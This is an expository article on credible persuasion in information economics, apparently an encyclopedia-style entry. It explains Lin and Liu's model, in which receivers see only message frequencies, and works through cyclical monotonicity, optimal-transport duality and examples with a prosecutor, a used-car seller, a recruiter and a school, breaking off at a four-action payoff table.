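# Credible persuasion when receivers can audit only the distribution of messages

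## Why it matters whether a reporting rule can be observed

Credible persuasion, a concept in information economics, concerns an informed party who reports on many cases to someone who can count the reports but cannot see how they were chosen. An employer, for instance, may know what share of a university's grades are A's without knowing how the university decided who got one. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, found that how far such reports should be trusted depends on what the informed party wants. In some settings, publishing a count of the reports works as well as a binding promise to follow a stated policy. In others, such as a market where only the seller knows the quality of the goods, a published count does not let the seller convey anything useful.

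Their model modifies an older one, Bayesian persuasion, in which the informed party can make that binding promise.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor (the sender) reports to a judge (the receiver), who then convicts or acquits a defendant. The state, meaning the fact that matters for the decision, is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Before the report, the prosecutor and judge share a prior belief that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent, and 0 otherwise, so he convicts whenever he believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 he is indifferent and is assumed to convict.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth.

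She reports by sending a message, "guilty" or "innocent". Her reporting rule is the set of probabilities with which each state produces each message. The judge knows the rule, reads the message and works out a new probability of guilt, his posterior belief, by Bayes' rule:

posterior = (prior × probability that a guilty defendant gets this message) ÷ (overall probability of this message)

If the prosecutor sends the same message about everyone, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If she always reveals the truth, he convicts 30% of defendants. She can do better by mixing some of the innocent in with the guilty. Suppose every guilty defendant gets the message "guilty", and so does a fraction x of the innocent. On reading "guilty", the judge then holds the posterior

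0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x)

This probability is at least 0.5 exactly when 0.7x ≤ 0.3, or x ≤ 3/7. At x = 3/7, the judge receives the message "guilty" for 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of defendants and convicts them all. The remaining 4/7 of innocent defendants get the message "innocent". No guilty defendant gets that message, so the judge acquits them, certain that they are innocent.

No reporting rule, even one with more messages, can make the judge convict in more than 60% of cases. By Bayes' rule, his posterior probabilities of guilt, averaged over all the messages he might read, must equal his prior of 0.3, as they do here (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If he convicts in a share c of cases, and each time assigns guilt a probability of at least 0.5, those cases alone contribute at least 0.5c to the average. So 0.5c cannot exceed 0.3, and c cannot exceed 0.6.

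This result does not require the judge to be gullible. He knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed her rule to win as many convictions as possible. He still convicts 60% of defendants, because a defendant reported as "guilty" is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

### Where the example uses commitment

The odds are even only if the prosecutor follows the rule. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law requires her to do so. She chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) before she knows the truth, and she must then report its full outcome truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. In this literature, commitment means that the sender picks a reporting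 rule in advance and cannot depart from it afterwards.

Without the legal duty, a prosecutor who knows who is guilty can write what she likes. If the judge trusts the announced rule, he convicts whenever he reads "guilty". The rule requires her to send "innocent" for 4/7 of the innocent defendants, and she loses a conviction each time, so she would rather always send "guilty". But then the message carries no information, and a judge who anticipates this stays at his prior of 0.3 and acquits everyone. Her conviction rate drops from 60% to zero, so she would rather be bound by the rule than free to lie.

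The prosecutor's temptation comes from the 3/7 probability. Two innocent defendants with identical files can get different messages by chance, and the prosecutor strictly prefers one message to the other. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, proved a general version of this connection. With finitely many states and actions, and setting aside coincidental ties in the payoffs, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when her best rule has to randomize.

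One half of their argument is that if the best rule assigns each state a single message for certain, the sender needs nobody to hold her to it. Suppose that in some state she would prefer an action that she induces in another state. She could then have written a slightly different rule that sends the other state's message in this state with some tiny probability. Without ties, such a small change in the receiver's beliefs would leave his best action the same, so she would gain. That contradicts the assumption that the rule was the best, so in every state she must be content to send the message it assigns.

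Such cases are fairly common. When both parties' payoffs are drawn at random, with two actions and many states, commitment has no value about a quarter of the time. Kamenica and Lin apply the theorem to schools. They count grading as fair if students who are alike in every respect that matters to the school or to employers get the same grade. If a school would gain by committing to a grading policy, even one that fixes only how many of each grade it awards, it must prefer to grade unfairly.

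### What the receiver can check at the two extremes

Under full commitment the receiver observes both the rule and the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this a reasonable approximation in several settings. Medical journals require researchers to register a randomized trial before they enrol anyone, so readers can compare the design with the result. A soft drink maker may run its taste test in public. They also include senders who cannot avoid learning everything but can commit to a rule for disclosing it, such as a school that chooses a coarse grading policy or an agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. They show that no other form of communication gives the sender a higher payoff than full commitment does. The prosecutor's 60%, her optimum under full commitment, is therefore an upper bound on what she can achieve under weaker arrangements.

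Cheap talk is the other extreme. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined it as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. The receiver sees only the message. The sender knows the state and sends whatever serves her best given how he will react, and he interprets her messages with that in mind. In an equilibrium, neither side wants to change its behaviour given what the other does. There is always an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, and some games have no other kind. The prosecutor's game is one of these because she always wants the same one of two actions, a case that Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT.

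Cheap talk can still work when the sender and receiver want roughly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, in equilibrium, a sender who observes a number divides the possible values into intervals and tells the receiver only which interval contains it. In the version that Wolitzky works through, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants his action to match it, and the sender wants the action to exceed it by a fixed bias. With a bias of 0.1, she can convey at most whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent between the two reports. She reports truthfully on either side of 0.3 because a lower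 number makes her prefer "below" and a higher one "above". With a bias of 0.25 or more, she can convey nothing in equilibrium.

Between these extremes, a receiver might be able to verify many things. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) splits the commitment assumption into three: the receiver knows what information the sender gathered, the sender discloses all of it, and she cannot fabricate any. The paper drops the first two. Its sender privately runs as many experiments as she can and shows the receiver whichever results she likes, and he does not know how many she can run. She can still reach her full-commitment optimum, provided that she can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver has some response she likes no better than any action the optimal rule would bring about. A sender like the prosecutor repeats one experiment and shows its most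 favourable result. The experiment has to be more demanding than the one she would have committed to, because the receiver allows for the results she may be hiding.

Verifiable evidence does not always give the sender her full-commitment payoff. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) let her commit to a first, public experiment and then run more in secret. They found conditions under which she falls short of that payoff in every equilibrium. In both models, the receiver can trust any single result the sender shows him, which is often not possible in practice.

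### Seeing the shares but not the assignment

Lin and Liu (2022), in the working version of *Credible Persuasion*, start from grades and credit ratings. A school may want to inflate its grades to improve its job placement record, and a rating agency may publish higher ratings in exchange for future business. Both can announce a policy, but outsiders can seldom monitor whether they keep to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow had offered grading as an example of commitment, so the disagreement is empirical, and Lin and Liu's doubt seems the more natural starting point for an employer who has never seen an exam script. Outsiders can often see the totals, however, since many universities publish their grade distributions and the distribution of rating scores is also public.

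In Lin and Liu's model, the receiver sees his own message and the message distribution (the overall share of each message), but not which states produced which messages. If a university has announced a certain mix of A's, B's and C's, employers will notice if it starts giving everyone an A, but not if it keeps the same mix and gives the A's to different students.

A receiver can observe the distribution of messages only if there are many messages to count. With a single defendant and a single message, a judge could not observe that 60% of messages are "guilty". Lin and Liu therefore interpret the model as describing a population, in which the sender labels a very large number of items using one reporting rule. The prior is then the known composition of the batch, with 30% of the defendants guilty, rather than a belief about one case. Similarly, labeling an innocent defendant "guilty" with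 probability 3/7 means that 3/7 of the innocent defendants get that label. The receiver takes the items one at a time and acts on each label, knowing what is in the batch and how often the sender uses each label.

Per hundred defendants, the prosecutor's optimal rule looks like this:

| | Labelled "guilty" | Labelled "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
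| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In all three cases, the judge knows the right-hand column, because it is his prior. Under full commitment, he also knows the four middle cells. Under cheap talk, he knows none of those cells and cannot check the bottom row. In Lin and Liu's case, he knows the bottom row, which is the distribution of messages, but has to take the four middle cells on trust.

The totals rule out the lie that undermined the prosecutor under cheap talk. If she labels everyone "guilty", the count is 100 instead of the 60 she announced, and the judge can respond by treating her labels as worthless. But the totals don't show how many of the 60 defendants she labels "guilty" are guilty. Call that number k. Any k from 0 to 30 fits both sets of totals, so the judge sees 60 "guilty" labels and 40 "innocent" ones in every case. The true probability that a defendant labeled "guilty" is guilty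 is k/60. At k = 30 it is 0.5, as she announced. At k = 18 it is 0.3, the same as the prior, and the labels carry no information. At k = 0 everyone she labels "guilty" is innocent, and three quarters of those she labels "innocent" are guilty.

The population reading is idealized because it ignores chance variation. In a random batch of 100 defendants, the number of guilty ones would typically differ from 30 by four or five, and a judge could not be sure whether an unexpected count came from cheating or luck. Lin and Liu assume a batch so large that this variation evens out. They also check a finite version, in which the sender must use each message a fixed number of times, and find that it approaches the idealized one as the batch grows, except in cases that depend on ties. A change in the population's composition is a harder problem to dismiss. If a school admits a stronger class one year,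 the employer's prior is out of date, and the share of A's he expects no longer matches the actual students.

The freedom to vary k does harm only if the sender can gain from using it. The prosecutor can't, since she wins sixty convictions whichever sixty defendants she labels "guilty". A used-car seller who would rather keep her best cars does care which ones carry the label that makes buyers pay. Lin and Liu call a reporting rule credible when, given how the receiver responds to each message, the sender can't do better by reassigning messages while keeping the share of each message the same.

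## What credibility requires and how to test for it

### The used-car seller

Lin and Liu introduce their idea with a seller who knows the quality of every car she offers and a buyer who doesn't. The proportions match the courtroom example: 30% of the cars are good, 70% are bad, and the buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller labels each car "pass" or "fail", and every car that sells goes at the same fixed price. The payoffs are:

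| | Seller, if the car sells | Seller, if it doesn't | Buyer, if he buys | Buyer, if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad car | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The seller gets 2 from selling either car. An unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad car is worth nothing, so she gains 1 by selling a good car and 2 by selling a bad one.

Suppose the buyer can see her rule. Let g be the good cars she sells and b the bad cars she sells, each as a share of all her cars. Her payoff per car is

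2(g + b) + (0.3 − g) = 0.3 + g + 2b

The buyer buys the cars that pass only if b is no larger than g, and g cannot exceed 0.3, so the seller does best by setting g = b = 0.3. This is the prosecutor's rule again. She passes every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, sells 60% of her stock and gets 1.2. If she disclosed nothing, she would sell nothing and get 0.3.

Now suppose the buyer sees only that 60% of the cars pass. The seller can fail all the good cars and pass bad ones in their place. Out of a hundred cars, she passes 60 of the 70 bad ones and fails the other 10 along with the 30 good ones. The buyer sees the usual 60 passes and keeps buying, and her payoff rises to

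0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5

The buyer, who broke even on average under the announced rule, now loses 0.6 per car on the lot. Smaller swaps also benefit the seller. If k of the 60 passed cars are good, her total is 150 − k, so she gains 1 each time she passes a bad car in place of a good one.

### Credible rules and stable outcomes

To make their definition of credibility precise, Lin and Liu write a reporting rule as a joint distribution λ(θ, m), the share of all cases that are in state θ and get message m. The seller's announced rule consists of four such shares: 0.3 good and passed, 0 good and failed, 0.3 bad and passed, 0.4 bad and failed. The shares for each state add up to the prior, μ₀, and those for each message to the message distribution. Knowing only these totals, the receiver cannot distinguish λ from any other rule in the set

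D(λ) = {λ′ : λ′ has state shares μ₀ and the same message shares as λ}

An undetectable deviation is a switch from λ to another member of D(λ). *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) describes the same set through the receiver's beliefs. The sender may replace the true posteriors behind her messages with any others whose average, weighted by the message shares, is still the prior. The seller's announced rule has posteriors of 0.5 after "pass" and 0 after "fail". Her swap changes them to 0 and 0.75. With message shares of 0.6 and 0.4, both pairs average to the prior of 0.3.

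Let σ(m) be the action that the receiver takes after message m, and let u_S(θ, a) be the sender's payoff when he takes action a in state θ. The rule λ is credible, given σ, if no λ′ in D(λ) gives the sender a higher value of

Σ u_S(θ, σ(m)) × λ′(θ, m), summed over all states and messages

The comparison holds the receiver's strategy σ fixed because he sees the same message frequencies under each rule and so has no reason to change his behaviour. It excludes rules that would change those frequencies, because he would notice the change. A rule that only ties with the alternatives still counts as credible, so the prosecutor's rule qualifies even though she has no strict incentive to keep to it.

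Lin and Liu also impose a condition on the receiver. They call the pair (λ, σ) receiver incentive compatible if each σ(m) is his best action given the posterior that message m produces under λ. He calculates this posterior as if the sender had followed her rule, which is reasonable only if the rule is credible. When credibility and receiver incentive compatibility both hold, each party responds optimally to the other, as in a Nash equilibrium, except that the sender chooses only among the rules in D(λ). An outcome π(θ, a), the joint distribution of states and actions, is stable if some pair (λ, σ) that meets both conditions produces it.

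As with cheap talk, there is always a stable outcome in which the messages mean nothing. Every message leads to the same action, so the sender gains nothing from a reshuffle. In the used-car example, the buyer never buys in this outcome, and Lin and Liu prove that no stable outcome has any sales.

Lin and Liu limit the receiver to pure strategies, meaning one definite action after each message. Their 2021 draft explains that this sets aside receivers who randomize to deter the sender, and adds that the analysis extends to such receivers. The restriction can matter because a receiver who is indifferent between two actions can sometimes mix them in proportions that remove the sender's gain from a reshuffle. Jain's version of the model allows this. Mixing would not help the car buyer. If he buys passed cars with probability q and failed cars with a lower probability r, the seller still gains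 q − r each time she exchanges the labels of a good passed car and a bad failed one.

### The theorem

Checking a rule against every member of D(λ) looks laborious, since there are usually infinitely many. Lin and Liu's Theorem 1 replaces that search with a condition on the outcome alone. Writing u_R for the receiver's payoff, an outcome π is stable if and only if it satisfies both of these:

1. **Obedience.** For every action a that occurs and every alternative a′, the sum over states of π(θ, a) × u_R(θ, a) is at least the sum of π(θ, a) × u_R(θ, a′).
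2. **Cyclical monotonicity.** For every list of state-action pairs (θ₁, a₁), …, (θₙ, aₙ) that occur with positive probability,

u_S(θ₁, a₁) + u_S(θ₂, a₂) + … + u_S(θₙ, aₙ) ≥ u_S(θ₁, a₂) + u_S(θ₂, a₃) + … + u_S(θₙ, a₁)

Obedience restates the receiver's condition in terms of actions. The left side of the second inequality is the sender's payoff from the listed state-action pairs. The right side is what her payoff would be if each state were paired with the next action in the list, and the last state with the first action.

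The used-car seller's announced rule includes the pairs (good, buy) and (bad, don't buy), which give her a total payoff of 2 + 0 = 2. Swapping the actions raises the total to 1 + 2 = 3, so the rule fails the condition.

The theorem can use actions in place of messages because the receiver plays a pure strategy. If two messages lead to the same action, the sender gains nothing by moving cases between them, so fixing the share of each message restricts her exactly as much as fixing the share of each action.

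Obedience depends on how often each pair occurs, and so on the prior, while cyclical monotonicity depends only on which pairs occur. One good car that sells and one bad car that doesn't are enough to show that the seller's rule isn't credible, however rare such cars are. A change in the make-up of the population can easily cause obedience to fail, but cyclical monotonicity still holds as long as the same pairs keep occurring.

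**Why credibility implies cyclical monotonicity.** Suppose cyclical monotonicity fails for some list of pairs (θᵢ, aᵢ). The sender can take a share ε of cases from each pair and give them the next action, aᵢ₊₁, with ε small enough that no pair loses more cases than it has. Every state keeps its total, because its cases only change action. Every action keeps its total too, because aᵢ loses ε of cases from θᵢ and gains ε from the previous state in the list. The sender's payoff rises by ε times the amount by which the right side of the inequality exceeds the left. The receiver cannot detect this profitable deviation, so the rule was not credible. Peyré (2025) uses the same method in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* to prove the corresponding result for continuous distributions, moving small neighbourhoods of points instead of single cells.

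**Why cyclical monotonicity implies credibility.** Here one has to rule out every undetectable deviation, including complicated ones that move many cases at once. Divide the population into small blocks of equal size, each in one state. Take a block that the deviation moves from action a₁ to action a₂. The total at a₂ must not rise, so some other block has to leave a₂, perhaps for a₃, which forces another block out of a₃. There are finitely many blocks and each takes the place of exactly one other, so the chain eventually returns to the place that the first block left. That closes a cycle. Set those blocks aside and start again with any block that still has to move. In the end the whole deviation consists of separate cycles, and its total gain is the sum of theirs. If no cycle brings a gain, neither does the deviation. (Equal blocks require probabilities that are fractions with a common denominator.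 Lin and Liu handle other cases by approximation in this informal argument.)

A cycle that passes through the same action twice can be split there into two shorter cycles. If the long cycle was profitable, at least one of the shorter ones must be too. So it is enough to check cycles in which no action appears twice, and these can't be longer than the number of actions. Lin and Liu conclude that the theorem requires only a finite number of checks. If the receiver has just two actions, such as buying or not buying, only two-way swaps need to be checked.

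### A deviation that needs three moves

With three or more actions, two-way swaps may not be enough. Suppose a recruiter has 90 candidates, 30 engineers, 30 writers and 30 accountants, and labels each with one of the three occupations. The employer can't judge the candidates and gives each the job on the label. He gets 1 for a candidate in the right job and 0 otherwise. The recruiter earns commissions that depend on both the person and the job (the numbers are invented for illustration):

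| | Engineering job | Writing job | Accounting job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Writer | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Accountant | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If she labels everyone correctly, the employer is right to follow her labels, and she earns 90 × 2 = 180. If she swaps the labels of the engineers and the writers, the engineers bring 3 each in writing jobs but the writers bring nothing in engineering jobs, so her total drops to 90 + 0 + 60 = 150. Each of the other two swaps also reduces her total to 150. Someone who tested only two-way swaps would conclude that honest labelling was credible.

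Honest labelling isn't credible here because the recruiter can earn more by labelling all the engineers as writers, all the writers as accountants and all the accountants as engineers. Every candidate then brings a commission of 3, and she earns 270. The employer still sees 30 labels of each kind, although everyone is in the wrong job. In terms of the theorem, the three honest pairs bring 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and the rotated pairs bring 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Honest labelling would become credible if the commissions of 3 fell to 2 or less.

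Peyré points out a similar case in geometry, where no swap of two destinations improves on a small rotation of the plane, but the rotation is not the best way to match points to destinations. Suppose six points are evenly spaced around a circle and each moves to the next point's position. Swapping any two destinations increases the total squared distance travelled, but shifting all six destinations back by one place reduces it to zero.

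### Prices on messages

Lin and Liu's formal proof uses a result from optimal transport instead of blocks. Fahli and Galichon (2026) set out the basic problem in *Optimal Transport in Economics*. A planner has a fixed quantity of each type on one side, must fill a fixed capacity for each type on the other, and wants to maximize the total surplus from the matches. A sender who considers undetectable deviations faces the same problem, with states on one side, messages on the other, and u_S(θ, σ(m)) as the surplus from matching state θ with message m.

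Every such problem has a companion, its dual, which looks for values instead of matches. Choose a value w(θ) for each state and a price p(m) for each message so that

w(θ) + p(m) ≥ u_S(θ, σ(m)) for every state and message

If we multiply each inequality by the share of cases with that state and message, then add the results, we find that the sender's payoff is at most the average of w over the states plus the average of p over the messages. Both averages depend only on the totals for each state and each message, so the bound applies to every rule in D(λ). By the Kantorovich duality theorem, the lowest such bound equals the highest payoff the sender can reach. At the optimum, the inequality holds with equality for every state-message pair that occurs.

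For the car seller, let a pass have price 2 and a fail price 0, and let good cars have value 1 and bad cars value 0. All four inequalities hold, and the bound is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.5. She earned that amount by failing all her good cars, so no undetectable deviation would earn her more.

The word "price" fits because of what would happen if the sender had to buy her messages. Suppose she could use each message as often as she liked but paid p(m) every time. A rule is credible exactly when some set of prices would make her choose it anyway, so that for every state θ and every message m it receives,

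u_S(θ, σ(m)) − p(m) ≥ u_S(θ, σ(m′)) − p(m′) for every other message m′

No prices on the labels would make the seller willing to follow her announced rule. The rule passes some bad cars and fails others, so she must be indifferent between the two labels for a bad car, and a pass must therefore cost exactly 2 more than a fail. But for a good car a pass is worth only 1 more to her than a fail, so at those prices she would fail all the good cars. In Lin and Liu's model, a message's price measures how much the sender would give to use it one more time when the number of uses is fixed, and nobody actually pays it.

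Economists first encountered cyclical monotonicity in a setting where people do pay. Jean-Charles Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) concerns a designer who wants to give each type of customer a particular bundle of goods but can't observe each customer's type. She needs prices at which every type prefers the bundle meant for it. Rochet's *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024) restates his theorem that such prices exist if and only if the assignment of bundles to types is cyclically monotone.

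It is simple to show that cyclical monotonicity holds if prices make each type prefer its own bundle. For each type in a cycle, the type's own bundle must be at least as good as the next one, net of prices. When these inequalities are added up, each price appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the cyclical monotonicity condition. The recruiter's example shows how prices fail when the condition does. To keep engineers under the engineering label, the writing label would have to cost at least 1 more than the engineering label. To keep writers in place, the accounting label would have to cost at least 1 more than the writing label, and to keep accountants in place, the engineering label would have to cost at least 1 more than the accounting label. Together, these requirements are impossible to meet, because the engineering label would have to cost at least 3 more than itself.

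Rochet describes the converse as much less obvious, but we can construct the prices. We first set the price of one action that occurs to zero. For any other action, we consider every chain of moves that leads to it from the first action, where each move takes a state from the action it has to another, and add up the sender's gains along each chain. The price is the largest total. A largest total exists because no cycle brings a gain, so adding cycles to a chain can't raise its total.

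Rahman (2011), in *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, explains why detection and payment lead to the same condition. His principal pays an agent according to the agent's report and a signal that may be related to the truth. If a pattern of lying changes the joint distribution of reports and signals, the principal can reward the combinations that lying makes rarer and charge for those it makes more common. With large enough amounts, the lie stops paying. But if the pattern leaves the distribution unchanged, the agent's expected payment is the same as under honesty, whatever the payment scheme. Rahman concludes that with finitely many types, payments can induce honest reports if and only if every undetectable deviation is unprofitable. (With infinitely many types he needs more. Deviations that are almost undetectable must also be almost unprofitable.)

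For a given set of receiver responses, then, holding a school to a fixed number of A's makes the same grading rules credible as having it pay a well-chosen fee for each A. Rochet's designer can assign bundles as she pleases, but Lin and Liu's sender must also satisfy obedience, which means that her messages must lead to actions the receiver himself wants to take.

### States and actions that have an order

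In many applications one can rank the states and the actions, for example from low to high quality and from rejection to acceptance. The test is then much simpler if the sender's payoff is supermodular. This means that for any states θ > θ′ and actions a > a′,

u_S(θ, a) − u_S(θ, a′) ≥ u_S(θ′, a) − u_S(θ′, a′)

The inequality means that the sender gains at least as much from the higher action in the higher state as in the lower one. The payoff is strictly supermodular if the inequality is always strict, and submodular if it is reversed. A sender who prefers the higher action in every state can have either kind of payoff, because the distinction depends on how her gain from that action varies with the state.

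An outcome is comonotone if higher states never receive lower actions. Ties are allowed, so two states may share an action and one state may be split between two. Lin and Liu's Lemma 1 has two parts:

- If the sender's payoff is supermodular, every comonotone outcome is cyclically monotone.
- If it is strictly supermodular, every cyclically monotone outcome is also comonotone.

The second part needs only a two-way swap. If an outcome isn't comonotone, some state receives a higher action than a state above it. A sender with strictly supermodular payoffs gains by swapping the two actions, so the outcome fails the test.

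For the first part, a series of exchanges can undo any rearrangement of the actions in a comonotone outcome. Each exchange gives the higher of two actions back to the higher of two states, which by supermodularity never lowers the sender's payoff. The rearranged outcome therefore can't have been better for the sender than the original.

In an example with three states and three actions, each numbered 1 to 3, the payoff is the state times the action. The sorted outcome yields a total of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. If states 1, 2 and 3 receive actions 2, 3 and 1, the total is 2 + 6 + 3 = 11. Swapping the actions of states 2 and 3 raises it to 2 + 2 + 9 = 13, and then swapping those of states 1 and 2 raises it to 14. The recruiter could profit from a rotation because no ordering of her candidates and jobs makes her commissions supermodular.

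Rochet's theorem simplifies in the same way. When types differ in one dimension and higher types always pay more for the next unit, suitable prices exist exactly when higher types never get less. His 1987 paper also shows that this kind of monotonicity is not enough when types differ in several dimensions. For example, a seller whose cars vary in both safety and comfort may have no single ranking to sort by, and then one has to check cycles again.

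Lemma 1 also reduces how much an outsider has to know. To apply the general condition, he needs to know the sender's payoff for every relevant pair of state and action. For an ordered problem, he needs to know only whether her gain from a higher action rises or falls as the state improves. That is often easier to judge, but not always, because he has to compare her gains across cases, and knowing that she generally wants high actions isn't enough for that.

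The car seller gains 2 from selling a bad car and 1 from selling a good one, so her payoff is strictly submodular. Reversing the order of the actions makes it strictly supermodular, so Lemma 1 applies with the direction reversed. Her rule is therefore credible only if better cars never receive a higher action than worse ones. If any good car sells, every bad car must sell too, and the buyer would refuse that mix.

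## The case that published frequencies can replace commitment

The car seller cannot be trusted to follow her rule because she gains more by selling a bad car than by selling a good one. Many other senders gain at least as much from the higher action when the state is good as when it is bad. Lin and Liu argue that a public record of message shares can serve these senders as well as a binding promise. If so, the commitment assumption is harmless in much of the research that relies on it.

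### When the state and the action do not interact

In the simplest case, the sender's payoff is the sum of two separate parts:

u_S(θ, a) = v(θ) + w(a)

The first part depends only on the state and the second only on the receiver's action. Lin and Liu's Observation 1 is that every obedient outcome is then stable. To prove it, take any undetectable deviation λ′ and write out the sender's payoff, with λ_M(m) for the share of message m:

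Σ v(θ) × μ₀(θ) + Σ w(σ(m)) × λ_M(m)

The first sum depends only on the make-up of the population and the second only on the message shares. An undetectable deviation changes neither, so every rule in D(λ) gives the sender the same payoff, and she cannot improve on λ. The cyclical monotonicity condition always holds with equality because the same v's and w's appear on both sides.

That leaves obedience as the only restriction. A sender with full commitment faces the same restriction, because a receiver who sees her rule still acts in his own interest after each message. A sender who only publishes her message frequencies can therefore bring about the same outcomes as one with full commitment, including the best one for her.

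If v is zero, the sender's payoff is state-independent, as in many models of persuasion, including some about voters and the media. The prosecutor is an example, with w equal to 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. Her 60% rule is obedient, so it is stable. With the share of "guilty" labels fixed at 60%, she gets the same conviction rate as if the law bound her to the rule, although she is indifferent about keeping to it. Her payoff could also fall with each guilty person on the docket, whatever the verdict. That loss would go into v and leave her incentives unchanged.

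Kamenica and Lin strengthen the case when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. If there are finitely many actions and she is never indifferent between two of them, then whenever cheap talk gives her the full-commitment optimum, giving no information does too. At the optimum, the receiver can't be mixing between two actions, because he would be indifferent between them and she would do better if he always took the one she prefers. Two messages also can't lead to different actions, because she would always send the one that leads to the action she prefers. So the receiver always takes the same action, and he would also choose it based on his prior alone.

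So whenever a sender of this kind could gain from informing the receiver under full commitment, cheap talk gives her less than her full-commitment optimum. By Observation 1, she can reach that optimum when the message shares are fixed.

### A school that prefers to place its best students

Lin and Liu's second example has the same proportions as the used-car lot, but the sender's preferences are reversed. A school knows that 30% of its students are strong and 70% are weak, and it marks each one "pass" or "fail". An employer wants to hire a student who is at least as likely to be strong as weak.

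| | School, if he hires | School, if he doesn't | Employer, if he hires | Employer, if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak student | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The school wants a job for everyone, but it gains 2 from placing a strong student and only 1 from placing a weak one.

Suppose first that the employer can see the grading rule. If the share of students who are strong and get jobs is g, and the share who are weak and get jobs is b, the school's payoff per student is 2g + b. The employer hires those who pass only if b is no larger than g, and g cannot exceed 0.3. The school therefore sets both to 0.3, which gives it

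2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9

This is the prosecutor's rule again. The school passes every strong student and 3/7 of the weak ones. If the school gave no information, the employer would hire nobody and the school would get 0. If it passed only the strong students, it would get 0.6.

Now suppose that the employer sees only that 60% of students pass. To deviate without changing that figure, the school has to fail a strong student for every extra weak student it passes. Each exchange loses it 2 and gains it 1. Out of a hundred students, if k of the 60 who pass are strong, the school's total is

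2k + (60 − k) = 60 + k

The school's total is highest at k = 30, which is the announced rule, so the school has a strict reason to keep to it, unlike the prosecutor. The school still gets 0.9, the same as with full commitment. The car seller's total, by contrast, was 150 − k, so each exchange made her better off.

If the share of passes were not fixed, the school would pass every weak student and the employer would hire nobody, just as the judge acquits everyone under cheap talk.

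### Two actions and aligned incentives

In the school example, the receiver chooses between two actions, and both parties' payoffs are supermodular. Lin and Liu prove in Proposition 3 that whenever both conditions hold, at least one full-commitment optimum is stable. If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, every full-commitment optimum is stable.

The proof relies on Mensch (2016), in *Monotone Persuasion*, who asked when a fully committed sender would choose a rule that gives higher actions to higher states. Suppose that her rule doesn't do this. Some cases in a high state θ get the low action a₁, while some in a lower state θ′ get the high action a₂. Exchange the actions of a small share ε from each group. The sender's payoff changes by

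ε × {[u_S(θ, a₂) − u_S(θ, a₁)] − [u_S(θ′, a₂) − u_S(θ′, a₁)]}

Supermodularity means that this amount is never negative. Both obedience conditions also still hold, so the receiver is willing to follow the messages even after he sees the new rule and revises his beliefs, as he does under full commitment. The cases that get the high action are now in better states on average and those that get the low action are in worse ones, so he has at least as much reason as before to take each action when it is recommended.

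If we start from an optimal rule and repeat the exchange until nothing is out of order, we reach a comonotone outcome that is also optimal. By Lemma 1, no undetectable deviation improves on it, so it is stable. If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, even one exchange would raise her payoff above the optimum, which is impossible, so every optimal rule must already be comonotone.

For example, suppose the school passes 25 strong and 20 weak students out of a hundred, and fails five strong ones. Its total is 70. If it instead passes those five strong students and fails five of the weak ones it had passed, the total rises to 75. The probability that a student who passes is strong rises from 25/45 to 30/45, so the employer still hires. He would still hire if the school also passed 15 more weak students, which would raise its total to the optimum of 90.

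Proposition 3 applies to many yes-or-no decisions, with any number of states. Lin and Liu illustrate it with Jia Xiang's study of physicians advising patients in Chinese hospitals. But the result concerns only the best stable outcome. The outcome in which the employer ignores all grades is also stable, and the proposition does not explain why the parties should settle on the better one.

### Three or more actions

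Mensch explains why the argument depends on there being only two actions. After an exchange, the receiver has a higher opinion of the cases that get the higher message. If a still higher action is available, he may switch to it, which the sender may not want.

Lin and Liu give an example in which credibility eliminates the sender's whole gain from persuasion, although both payoffs are strictly supermodular. The state is high with probability 0.6, and the receiver has four actions:

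| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, high state | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender, low state | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Receiver, high state | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Receiver, low state | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

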